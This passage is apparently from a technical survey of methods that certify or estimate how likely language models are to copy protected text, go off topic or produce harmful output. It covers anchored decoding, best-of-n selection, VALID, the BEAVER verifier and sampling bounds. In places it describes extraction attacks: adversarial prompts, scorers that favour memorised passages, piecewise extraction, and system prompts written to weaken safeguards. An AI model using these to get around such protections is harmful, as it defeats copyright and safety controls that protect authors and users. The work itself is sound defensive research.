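According to Vijayavallabh, He and colleagues use a setting of 3 nats. At that setting, the budget exceeds the surprisal of all 758 passages, so the certificate is vacuous for each of them. At 0.5 nats the certificate isn't vacuous, but it would still allow a model to write the median window in 63 per cent of its responses. A max-divergence budget of the same 100 nats would limit that probability to e^(100 − 159.8), about one in 10^26. He and colleagues also describe a max-divergence version of their method, which they report was more fluent but less factual than the KL version.

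This calculation has to use the budget rather than the measured usage, which is an average over ordinary prompts. A prompt designed to extract a memorised passage could use much more of the budget.

If a response consists only of the protected work, a longer work doesn't raise the k at which the certificate becomes vacuous, because the budget (k nats per token) and the surprisal (about 3.2 nats per token) both grow in proportion to length. A window inside a longer response gets weaker protection, because the decoder could use the whole response's budget on it. For a 50-token window with a surprisal of 159.8 nats in a 200-token response, the certificate becomes vacuous once k reaches 159.8/200, or about 0.8 nats per token.

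A vacuous certificate doesn't mean that copying happens. When Vijayavallabh paired nine reference models with models that had memorised protected passages, near-verbatim copying began when the allowance per token was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passage's average surprisal per token. The certificate was already vacuous for the median passage by then. The decoder never exceeded its budget in more than 100,000 responses, so the theorem and its accounting held up, but the budget was too large to protect the passages.

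Lowering the budget creates a different problem, because the decoder then has to follow the reference model closely for most of a long response. Imitating the stronger model on ordinary text uses about 0.86 nats per token, so a fixed budget of 20 nats covers about 23 tokens of imitation, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. Vijayavallabh proves a general version of this limit, that under a KL budget K, the expected number of tokens whose divergence exceeds ε is at most K/ε.

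Experiments on usefulness mostly agree. In the main comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the stronger model, an allowance of 0.5 nats gave no measurable improvement over the reference model alone. The same allowance did give an improvement with a lower temperature and a penalty on repeated words. A language model judged all of these comparisons, and its verdict stayed the same in only 29 to 37 per cent of cases when the order of the two texts was reversed. The researcher averaged over both orders to reduce this effect.

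The work is a single-author preprint with a correction note, and the author discloses using language models extensively to rewrite the text and check the proofs. Readers can check the short argument that the threshold depends on, but the measurements of copying and usefulness need independent replication.

### Choosing among drafts from the reference model

Vijayavallabh also analyses a much simpler method whose budget doesn't grow with the length of the response. It samples n complete drafts from the reference model, scores them in any way, and serves one. For the user to receive a response y, at least one of the n drafts must be y, which has probability at most n × R(y). The max-divergence is therefore at most ln n nats, however the drafts are scored.

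Serving the best of 64 drafts gives a budget of 4.16 nats, so any outcome is at most 64 times as likely as under the reference model. For the median 50-token window at the start of a response, this bounds the probability at about 10^(−67.6). If the reference model breaks a rule in one of every 100,000 responses, the served responses break it at a rate of at most 64 in 100,000. The bound is nearly tight when the scorer is adversarial. In the two-token example, the reference model writes X with probability 0.019, and a scorer that always ranks X highest among four drafts raises this to 1 − 0.981⁴ = 0.074, just below the limit of 0.076.

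The method gives up the stronger model. Every word that the user reads comes from the reference model, so no number of drafts can supply an ability or a fact that it lacks:

- On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, selection answered 19 per cent correctly and anchored decoding 62 per cent. But anchored decoding needed an allowance of 20 nats per token, at which it simply served the stronger model and its certificate was vacuous.
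- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reference model Comma-7B alone solved 32 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 32 drafts raised this to 55 per cent.
- In the main comparison on ordinary prompts, serving the best of 64 drafts gave a clear gain over a single draft. When the researcher let the stronger model use the chat format it was trained for, that model's own advantage over the reference model was more than twice as large.

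On a server that runs only the reference model, generating 64 drafts for selection also took 21.8 times as much computation as anchored decoding. When both methods used about the same amount of computation, selection had only two drafts to choose from and did slightly worse.

Choosing among n drafts can make any bad output of the reference model up to n times as likely. Vijayavallabh deliberately trained some reference models on protected passages and then let an adversarial scorer choose among 64 drafts. This made copying up to seven times as common as in the contaminated model alone. Using the same scorer with uncontaminated reference models resulted in no copying. Checking the reference model therefore matters more than checking the scorer, but it is difficult to prove that web-scale training data contains no protected text.

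Budgets add up over repeated queries. If a user sends m prompts and each response is the best of n fresh drafts, the max-divergence of the whole exchange is at most m × ln n, even if each prompt depends on earlier answers. This total stays below the median window's surprisal for up to 38 queries with 64 drafts each, or 76 queries with 8 drafts each.

This limit matters only for a passage collected piece by piece. The chance that any single response contains the whole window remains below 10^(−60) after 10,000 queries. To extract the passage in pieces, a user would need a scorer that favors it, for instance by always choosing the draft that continues the protected text. If developers can't rule out such a scorer, the limit of 38 applies jointly to all users who might share their results, which is far too strict for a public service. If they can trust the scorer, they can drop the limit in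 practice, although the proved bound stays the same.

One variant chooses among n drafts for each block of text before moving on to the next, so a response of B blocks has a budget of B × ln n. The correction note concerns an earlier draft's claim that this variant limits the probability of any short window, given all the text before it. A reviewer showed that the claim fails when the window starts in the middle of a block.

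The counterexample has blocks of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The reference model nearly always writes 00. It writes 10 about once in a million times and 11 about once in a billion. The decoder samples two drafts from it and outputs the one that ranks higher, with 11 ranked first, then 00, then 10. It outputs 10 only if both drafts are 10, so an output block that starts with 1 is almost always 11. After a first 1, the probability of a second 1 is 0.001 under the reference model and 0.9995 under the decoder. According to the old claim, the decoder could raise this probability by at most a factor of 4.

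The whole block is still within its limit, since neither 11 nor 10 is more than twice as likely as under the reference model. A bound on whole responses can therefore hold even if, after some rare prefix, the next token is a thousand times more likely than under the reference model. The corrected theorem applies to windows conditioned on the text up to the last block boundary.

### VALID and certificates for every prompt

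In work on copyright, the reference model is usually given the same prompt as the served model, so an attacker who can choose the prompt may be able to raise the probability of a violation under both. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a reference model that isn't given the prompt. The goal is to keep a chatbot on its topic, so that a health assistant can't give advice on tax fraud however a user phrases the request.

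Their method, VALID, combines a general language model L with a small guide model G trained only on text about the permitted topic. It works as follows:

1. Sample a response y from L, given the prompt x.
2. Compute L(y | x), the probability of the response given the prompt, and G(y), its probability under the guide without any prompt.
3. Accept y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold in bits per token.
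4. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and then decline to answer.

The theorem bounds the probability that the system returns a particular response y:

P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x.

If y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most that probability. There are at most T attempts, so the probability that the system returns y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x, so it holds for every prompt, including attacks that haven't been invented yet.

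An attacker who wants a specific off-topic response y usually looks for a prompt x that makes L more likely to write it. Under VALID, a higher L(y | x) may push the response over the threshold, and the system then never returns it. The best attack therefore raises L(y | x) only as far as the threshold allows.

The threshold scales with the length of the response because the log ratio grows with length. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives each token of an on-topic response probability 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, a difference of 1 bit per token. For an off-topic response, L still gives each token 0.1 but the guide gives it 0.01, a difference of 3.3 bits per token. Any per-token threshold k between 1 and 3.3 bits separates the two responses at every length. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would reject the on-topic response once it had more than 20 tokens.

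As a result, the strength of the certificate depends on length and on how surprising the guide finds the text. With k = 5 and a single attempt, the bounds are:

| Guide's average surprisal per token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^(−19) | 5 × 10^(−91) |
| 6 bits | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 8 × 10^(−31) |
| 5 bits or less | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

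A vacuous bound is harmless for on-topic responses, which the system should be free to give. But the bound gives little protection against an off-topic response of a few tokens, even if that response is unlikely under the guide model.

The researchers tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide was a 184-million-parameter network trained on about 200,000 questions and answers. The researchers set k so that the test wrongly rejected 10 per cent of on-topic responses. In each setting, 95 per cent of the off-topic test responses then had bounds below 10^(−10). For the medical system, the bounds on the off-topic responses were typically 10^24 times lower than the probability of L alone producing them from an ordinary prompt.

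Stricter certificates reject more good answers. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73.4 per cent of the questions in PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. The researchers then counted an answer as correct only if the system also accepted the benchmark's full written answer. With k strict enough to keep the probability of every off-topic test response below 10^(−5), the score was 66.7 per cent. With a limit of 10^(−10), it was 47.7 per cent.

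Each of these certificates bounds the probability of one exact response. The developers of a tax-fraud filter would care about the total probability of all responses that help with tax fraud. The sum of the individual bounds would bound this total, but Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable. They instead report the largest bound over a finite collection of off-topic responses, which doesn't account for the number of responses in the collection or for any response outside it.

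The sum of these bounds over all forbidden responses can easily be vacuous. Suppose the guide's surprisal is 8 bits per token and k = 5, so the bound for a response of N tokens is 2^(−3N) = 8^(−N). If forbidden text can be written with eight choices for each token, there are 8^N such responses and their bounds add up to 1. This gives no guarantee, even though at 100 tokens each bound is about 5 × 10^(−91).

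With a fixed threshold of K bits for the whole response, the same proof would bound the probability of any forbidden set of responses by 2^K × T times its probability under the guide. This guarantee would be much stronger, but the system would reject most long answers, including good ones.

Using a guide that never sees the prompt has other drawbacks. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax return, but a bad answer to how often to shower. The guide gives it the same probability in both cases, so a tax assistant could accept it for either question. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers. Their small guides also have a limited ability to represent meaning, and probably can't separate a correct medical statement from its opposite if the wording is similar. VALID can therefore keep a model on its topic, but it can't ensure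 that the answers on that topic are true or safe.

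## Computing bounds by exploring the possible continuations of one prompt

Anchored decoding and VALID both need a reference model and change the way the served model generates text. A developer who only wants to know how an existing model responds to one prompt can instead add up the probabilities of the responses that have the property. A program can't list every response, but it can list the most probable ones. Its total can differ from the true value by at most the probability it hasn't yet accounted for.

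### The continuation tree

The Markov chain of prefixes that can follow one prompt is a tree. Its root is the empty response, and each edge adds one token. A node's probability is the probability that the model's response starts with that node's prefix.

A program builds the tree by expanding nodes. Each expansion takes one forward pass on the prompt followed by the node's prefix, and that pass returns the probabilities of all the node's children.

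The probabilities of a node's children add up to the node's own probability. The leaves of a partly built tree are the nodes that the program hasn't expanded, so their probabilities always add up to 1. If responses have a length cap, the probabilities of the finished responses below any unfinished prefix also add up to the probability of that prefix.

### Bounds from a partly built tree

Some leaves are finished responses, and the oracle can label each of them as satisfying or violating the property. All other leaves are unresolved. Let S be the total probability of the leaves confirmed to satisfy the property, and V the total probability of those confirmed to violate it. Then

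S ≤ P(the response satisfies the property) ≤ 1 − V.

The first inequality holds because every response counted in S has the property, and the second because no response counted in V does. The true value equals S if every continuation of the unresolved leaves violates the property, and 1 − V if they all satisfy it. The bounds therefore differ by the unresolved probability. The argument holds regardless of how the network works.

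In the two-token model, take the property "X never appears":

| Forward passes | Prefix expanded | Confirmed without X | Confirmed with X | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | The prompt | 0 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | A | 0.891 | 0.009 | [0.891, 0.991] |
| 3 | B | 0.901 | 0.099 | [0.901, 0.901] |

After two passes, the probability that X appears is known to be between 0.009 and 0.109. A single per-token limit had to be at least 0.9 because of X's probability after B. In the tree, leaving B unexplored adds only 0.1 to the gap between the bounds, because the model writes B with probability 0.1.

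The first pass didn't change the bounds, because they change only when the oracle labels something. Each label brings them closer together, so a program can stop at any time and still report correct bounds.

### The most probable prefix first

Wadhwa and colleagues build their verifier, BEAVER, on these bounds. The version of November 2026 differs from earlier ones in scope and numbers. It works as follows:

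1. Start with the root as the only leaf and the bounds [0, 1].
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If it is a finished response, run the oracle on it and update the bounds. This takes no forward pass.
4. If it is unfinished, expand it with one forward pass and add its children as unresolved leaves.
5. Repeat until no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or until a budget of forward passes runs out.

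The tolerance ε limits the probability of each unresolved leaf, not their total. In an example from the paper, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command, and the oracle rejects commands that delete files or change permissions. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight passes with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. Each unresolved leaf has a probability of at most 0.06, but their probabilities add up to 0.33.

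Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes, if it starts from the root and expands one prefix per pass. The proof has three steps:

1. Adding a token never raises the probability of a prefix. If a prefix has probability above ε, so does every shorter prefix on the path to it.
2. Any verifier must expand every unfinished prefix with probability above ε. If it skipped one, then either that prefix or a shorter one on the path to it would remain as an unresolved leaf above the tolerance.
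3. BEAVER expands these prefixes and no others, because it always takes the most probable leaf and stops when none is above ε.

The theorem also applies when the search runs out of budget. After any number of passes, BEAVER's most probable unfinished leaf is no more probable than the one any other search order would leave.

The number of passes is limited because each output has only one prefix of a given length. The probabilities of all prefixes of that length therefore add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With a cap of L tokens, BEAVER expands fewer than L/ε prefixes. For 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000 passes, although the full tree has 150,000^32 possible sequences.

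The theorem is about reaching a tolerance, not about reaching a verdict on a prompt quickly. BEAVER explores branches in an order that doesn't depend on what the oracle has found so far. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that favours branches close to earlier violations. On 300 prompts about insecure code, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, this rule used 30 per cent more passes but left 122 prompts undecided instead of 143.

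Storing 150,000 children for every expanded node would take too much memory. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable children, drops the least probable ones that together hold up to 1 per cent of the probability, and stores at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. It adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, as if every discarded response satisfied the property. The lower bound needs no correction because it counts only confirmed responses. The bounds therefore remain sound for the untruncated model, though the gap between them is always at least the discarded total. In the experiments, that total averaged 0.024 or less on each task.

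For safety properties in the formal sense, BEAVER can also check unfinished prefixes and count the full probability of any violating prefix as a violation. In the shell example, this saves three passes and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83. For insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues assume that if a detector rule matches partial code, it also matches every continuation.

### Results on responses of 16 or 32 tokens

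The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combines a request with a system prompt designed to weaken the model's safeguards.

| Task | What counts as a violation | Cap | Tolerance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The response contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails | 16 tokens | 0.01 | 500 passes |
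| Insecure code | The code completion matches a rule of a detector for insecure C and C++ | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 2,500 passes |
| Toxicity | A classifier gives any prefix of the response a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 2,500 passes |

BEAVER calls a prompt risky if it proves that the violation probability is above 0.1, and safe if it proves that it is at most 0.1. Otherwise the prompt stays undecided.

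The comparison method samples complete responses at temperature 1 and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are sound, like BEAVER's, whereas estimates based on how often violations occur hold only with a stated confidence. The comparison method stops as soon as it reaches a verdict, while BEAVER continues until it reaches its tolerance.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided with sampling | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided with sampling |
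|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

Across the five models, BEAVER left 46 per cent of the insecure-code prompts undecided, compared with 59 per cent for sampling. On toxicity, BEAVER left 21 per cent undecided, compared with 78 per cent for sampling. It also proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as sampling did, while sampling used 4.4 times as many forward passes. On privacy, both methods left about 6 per cent undecided, but sampling used 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

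The large difference on toxicity probably comes more from the prefix checks than from the search order. For Gemma-3-12B, the average lower bounds of the two methods were close, at 0.031 and 0.020, but the upper bounds were 0.317 for BEAVER and 0.954 for sampling. When BEAVER finds a toxic prefix, it counts all the continuations as violations, while the sampling method subtracts only the probability of the exact response it drew from its upper bound. On privacy, where BEAVER checks only finished responses, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts. Sampling with the same prefix checks would probably do much better on toxicity.

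Proving that a prompt is safe is harder than proving that it is risky. The program can prove that a prompt is risky by confirming violations with a total probability above 0.1, and a single bad prefix can be enough. To prove that a prompt is safe, it has to confirm good responses with a total probability of at least 0.9. It must follow each of these responses to its end, because a response with a clean prefix can still violate the property later.

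This shows when the tolerance changes. For Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered it in two steps, with a budget large enough for every prompt to reach it:

| Tolerance | Insecure code: passes per prompt | Distance between bounds | Undecided | Toxicity: passes per prompt | Distance between bounds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 | 82 | 0.268 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 | 561 | 0.224 | 103 |
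| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 95 |

Of the 77 insecure-code prompts settled at the lower tolerance, 69 were safe and 8 were risky. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance takes 5 to 7 times as many passes but removes less than 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty. If this trend continued for insecure code, reducing the average distance between the bounds to 0.01 would take tens of millions of passes per prompt.

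With the main experiments' settings, verification takes about two minutes per prompt. Running 32 prompts at a time, BEAVER finishes all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). On the toxicity task, the classifier takes 73 per cent of the time because BEAVER calls it on every node.

The verdicts vary slightly from run to run, even though the bounds are deterministic in theory. Two identical runs on Qwen3-4B disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. Each run's bounds are proven for the probabilities it received, so a prompt close to the 0.1 threshold can change category between runs.

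### Searching only for violations

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same tree to prove lower bounds on the probability of harm. When their program reaches a prefix that the oracle labels harmful, it adds the prefix's probability to a running total and stops exploring below it. Exploring more of the tree can only raise the total, so for a safety property the total is a valid lower bound at every stage.

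The bounds are also sound whatever order the program explores the branches in. Nazeri and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm, and they don't have to prove anything about it. With a bad heuristic, the program finds less harm, but its bounds are still correct.

Responses have up to 128 tokens, and each method can generate 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in the reported comparisons, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search gave a positive lower bound in nearly every case, ranging from about 10^(−34) to 10^(−6).

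The smallest of these bounds add little to the fact that softmax never assigns a probability of zero. A bound near 10^(−6) matters more to a service that answers millions of requests.

The search also leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. For one prompt to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1, it gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10^(−7) on the probability of harm. Sampling gave an upper bound of 0.052 at 95 per cent confidence, about 100,000 times as high.

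On its own, the method can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe, because it gives no upper limit on the probability of a harmful response. Computing that limit would require adding up the probabilities of responses confirmed to be harmless, and a search directed at harm completes few of them.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and ran it on 50 prompts from each of two tasks. On each prompt it received a budget equal to the number of passes that BEAVER had used:

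| Task and model | Risky: BEAVER | Risky: Nazeri and colleagues | Undecided: BEAVER | Undecided: Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 21 | 38 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 21 | 37 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 20 | 44 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 3 | 30 |

The competing tool's developers made the comparison by checking whether violations have a probability above 0.1. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations, where BEAVER could use its whole budget on ordinary refusals because it takes the most probable prefix first.

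### What truncation does to a guarantee

LLMCHECKER, the tool of Gross and colleagues, also builds a tree for one prompt, but it fixes the shape of the tree in advance:

1. At each prefix, keep the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never more than k tokens.
2. Send the remaining probability to an end state that stands for everything discarded at that point.
3. Repeat for every kept token until the text has L new tokens.
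4. Pass the resulting Markov chain, with the numbers attached to its states, and a PCTL formula to Storm.

Storm then computes the exact probability of the formula in the truncated tree, which can be very different from its probability in the full model. If every step keeps at least a share α of the probability, the tree keeps at least α^L of the total after L steps. With α = 0.95 and 20 tokens, that is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The tree can then be missing up to 64 per cent of the probability, so even if it contains no violation, the probability of a violation in the full model could be as high as about 0.64.

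If a search keeps 95 per cent of the probability at each step, the share it is guaranteed to keep over a 500-token response is less than one part in 100 billion. To guarantee at least 90 per cent over the whole response, it would have to keep about 99.98 per cent at each step.

The α^L guarantee also fails if the limit of k tokens ever applies before the total probability of the kept tokens reaches α. The limit shrinks the tree most where many next tokens are plausible, so it also discards the most probability there.

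Gross and colleagues tested texts of 2 to 10 new tokens after very short prompts. The last column below is not from their paper. It adds the largest amount of probability that truncation could have discarded, on the assumption that the limit of k tokens never applied:

| Model | Event | α | States in the tree | Time | Probability in the tree | Highest possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
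| Gemma-2B | Continues a famous line of *Lolita* closely | 0.9 | 1,843 | 1.5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-7B | Same event | 0.9 | 1,823 | 2 minutes | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2B | Text about a player leans towards male terms | 0.8 | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | Same event | 0.8 | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.037 | 0.71 |

All four rows use five new tokens. The ranges for the two Gemma models overlap, so they don't prove that the larger model is more likely to copy the novel. In a test of readability over ten tokens, the tree used α = 0.6 and at most three tokens per step. The share of the probability it is guaranteed to cover is then at most 0.6 per cent, so a low result may mostly reflect the discarded text.

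Whether a formula's result carries over from the tree to the full model depends on whether the formula sets a minimum or a maximum probability. The end states for discarded text never count as reaching the event, so the tree's probability of reaching it is a lower bound on the model's. A formula such as P≥0.3 [F copied] that holds in the tree therefore also holds in the model. A formula such as P≤0.05 [F harmful] can hold in the tree but fail in the model, and most safety requirements have this form. The tree records how much probability went into these end states, and adding that amount gives a sound upper bound. BEAVER treats the probability it discards in the same way.

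Gross and colleagues also ran Gemma-2B for two tokens with a much looser limit on k, and the probability of male terms changed only from 0.004 to 0.005. This suggests truncation can be harmless over a few tokens, but losses build up with each further step.

Kapoor and colleagues use the same truncation rule in their method, bounded continuation analysis (October 2026). They add up the probabilities directly, without Storm, and run the network on all prefixes of the same length together. This batching doesn't change the number of prefixes, but it lets the graphics processor handle them in L rounds.

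Of the four models whose greedy refusals were compared, Mistral-7B had the highest probability of harmful continuations, at 0.211. The probability was 0.004 for both sizes of Qwen2.5 and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The low figures are hard to interpret. The paper's stated settings are α = 0.99, two tokens per step and eight tokens in total, which gives at most 256 continuations. The tree would keep at least 92 per cent of the probability if the two most probable tokens at each step always had at least 99 per cent between them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when they have less. A model that spreads its probability over many openings would lose more of it to truncation, and so could appear safer than it is. Eight tokens also give a judge very little text to assess.

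### Why length and entropy raise the cost

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. The number of unfinished prefixes with probability above ε determines how much computation BEAVER needs for a prompt. This number depends on the entropy at every step and on the number of steps.

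Suppose that a model always has two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and that no response violates the property. This model is very predictable, with an entropy of only 0.056 nats per token. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would need the following numbers of forward passes:

| Length of every response | Forward passes | Probability left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 528 | 0.04 |
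| 100 tokens | 5,050 | 0.26 |
| 200 tokens | 20,100 | 0.60 |
| 500 tokens | 27,065 | 0.993 |

At 32 tokens, the most probable response and all 32 responses with a single unlikely token are above the tolerance, and together they account for 96 per cent of the probability. At 500 tokens, only the most probable response is above it, and its probability is 0.0066. A lower tolerance would help, but the number of responses with two, three or more unlikely tokens grows very quickly.

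If the two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the search fails within ten tokens. By then there are 1,024 prefixes, each with a probability just below 0.001. BEAVER stops after 1,023 passes without resolving anything, and the bounds for any response of ten tokens or more are still [0, 1].

Real results follow the same pattern. On the privacy task, an email address has few plausible continuations, and BEAVER used an average of 19 passes per prompt. On insecure code it used 1,139. Wadhwa and colleagues also verified Qwen3-4B under decoders that make the distribution less random. For these runs, the bounds apply to the decoder's rescaled distribution and not to the raw one:

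| Decoder for insecure code | Passes per prompt | Distance between bounds | Undecided out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 1,134 | 0.248 | 144 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 531 | 0.042 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 305 | 0.011 | 9 |
| Greedy | 27 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who serves a model with the third setting can therefore get almost complete verdicts on 32-token responses. Greedy decoding allows only one response, so the search takes at most one pass per token.

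Thirty-two tokens is about two dozen English words. Current models often write answers of several hundred tokens, and reasoning models can write thousands before they answer. If the entropy averages 0.5 nats per token, a typical 500-token response has a probability of around e^(−250), or about 10^(−109). Any method that confirms good responses one at a time would need to confirm infeasibly many to reach a total probability of 0.9. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next step and acknowledge that the search space grows extremely fast with length.

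If a prompt is judged at risk of producing toxic text under a short length cap, that remains true under a longer cap, but a judgement that it is safe may not. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so a short search can measure how reliably a model begins with a refusal. But it covers only the first 6 per cent of a 500-token response.

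## Estimating violation probabilities by sampling

Tree search fails on long responses because each forward pass confirms so little probability. A developer can instead run the model as users would, label each finished response with the oracle and count the violations. The number of samples needed depends on how rare violations are, not on the length or entropy of the responses, and the method doesn't use the model's probabilities. However, its bounds hold only with a stated confidence, whereas those from tree search are sound.

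### Counting violations

With the prompt, decoder, length cap and oracle fixed, every sampled response violates the property with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The number of violations in n responses then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x violations) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x responses out of n.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, gives lower and upper limits for p from an observed count x. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is the value of p at which a count of x or lower would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The lower limit is the value at which a count of x or higher would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Whatever p is, intervals computed this way contain it at least 95 per cent of the time.

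A developer who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5 per cent on that side. If all n responses are clean, the limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n. The limit rises with every violation:

| Violations in n responses | Upper limit at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 4 | 9.2/n |

300 clean responses show that the violation probability is at most 1 per cent. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million clean responses, or 1.5 billion forward passes at 500 tokens each.

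Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which gives an upper limit of 3.7/n when none of the n sampled responses is a violation. Their reported upper limits range from 0.28 down to 0.04, which suggests that the token budget in their comparisons allowed between 11 and 95 sampled responses, depending on the length of the model's answers.

Testing many prompts lowers the confidence that every limit is correct. If a developer computes a separate 95 per cent limit for each of 300 prompts, up to 15 of the limits could be wrong on average. For all 300 to hold with 95 per cent confidence, each can have an error probability of only 0.05/300, which raises the limit for a sample with no violations from 3.0/n to 8.7/n.

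### Deciding when to stop

These limits assume that n doesn't depend on the results. Suppose p is barely above 1 per cent and a developer wants to show that it is at most 1 per cent. If the developer fixes n at 300 in advance and makes the claim only when there are no violations, the chance of a false claim is 0.049. One violation in 473 responses also supports a limit of 1 per cent, so a developer who sees one violation in the first 300 might sample 173 more. Allowing this raises the chance of a false claim to 0.075, and every further extension adds to it. Discarding failed batches and starting again is worse, because the chance that at least one of ten batches of 300 has no violations is 0.40.

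Anytime-valid methods give limits on p that stay correct however often the developer looks at the results. One such method calculates the probability of the observed results under each candidate value of p. It then averages this probability over all values between 0 and 1 and divides the average by each candidate's own probability. For the true value of p, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if sampling never stops. The developer can therefore rule out every candidate whose ratio has reached 20.

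After n clean responses, the ratio is 1 / ((n + 1)(1 − p)^n), which gives an upper limit on p of about (3.0 + ln(n + 1))/n. This limit is 2.9 per cent after 300 clean responses and falls to 1 per cent after almost 1,000.

A developer who commits to abandoning the test at the first violation avoids this penalty. If all n responses so far are clean, they can stop at any time and claim that the violation probability is at most 3/n. If the true probability is p, the claim is false only if the run began with at least 3/p clean responses, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

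### One prompt at two temperatures

Nazeri and colleagues give an example with no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. We can conclude little from counts this small. At 0.7, the interval's lower limit stays at zero however many clean responses are sampled. At 1.0, both limits jump with each harmful response, so the interval doesn't shrink steadily.

The example is weak evidence that the higher temperature is riskier. If both runs had n responses, the example's 99 per cent intervals are 0 to 5.3/n at temperature 0.7 and 0.7/n to 12.6/n at temperature 1.0, which overlap. If the risk were the same at both temperatures, all four harmful responses would come from the same run one time in eight.

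In larger tests, temperature has a modest and sometimes inconsistent effect. In a calibration run, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measured a failure rate of about 5.4 per cent at temperature 0, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1.0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which verdicts flipped rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature 0 to 23.6 per cent at 1.0. But the models complied with harmful requests least often at 1.0, possibly because their text was less coherent and so less useful.

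### Harm that appears after thousands of samples

Most safety tests draw only one or a few responses per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak text added. A trained judge scored every response. Each request stays fixed, so the randomness comes from sampling the responses.

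| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 per cent | 63.9 per cent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 per cent | 17.9 per cent |

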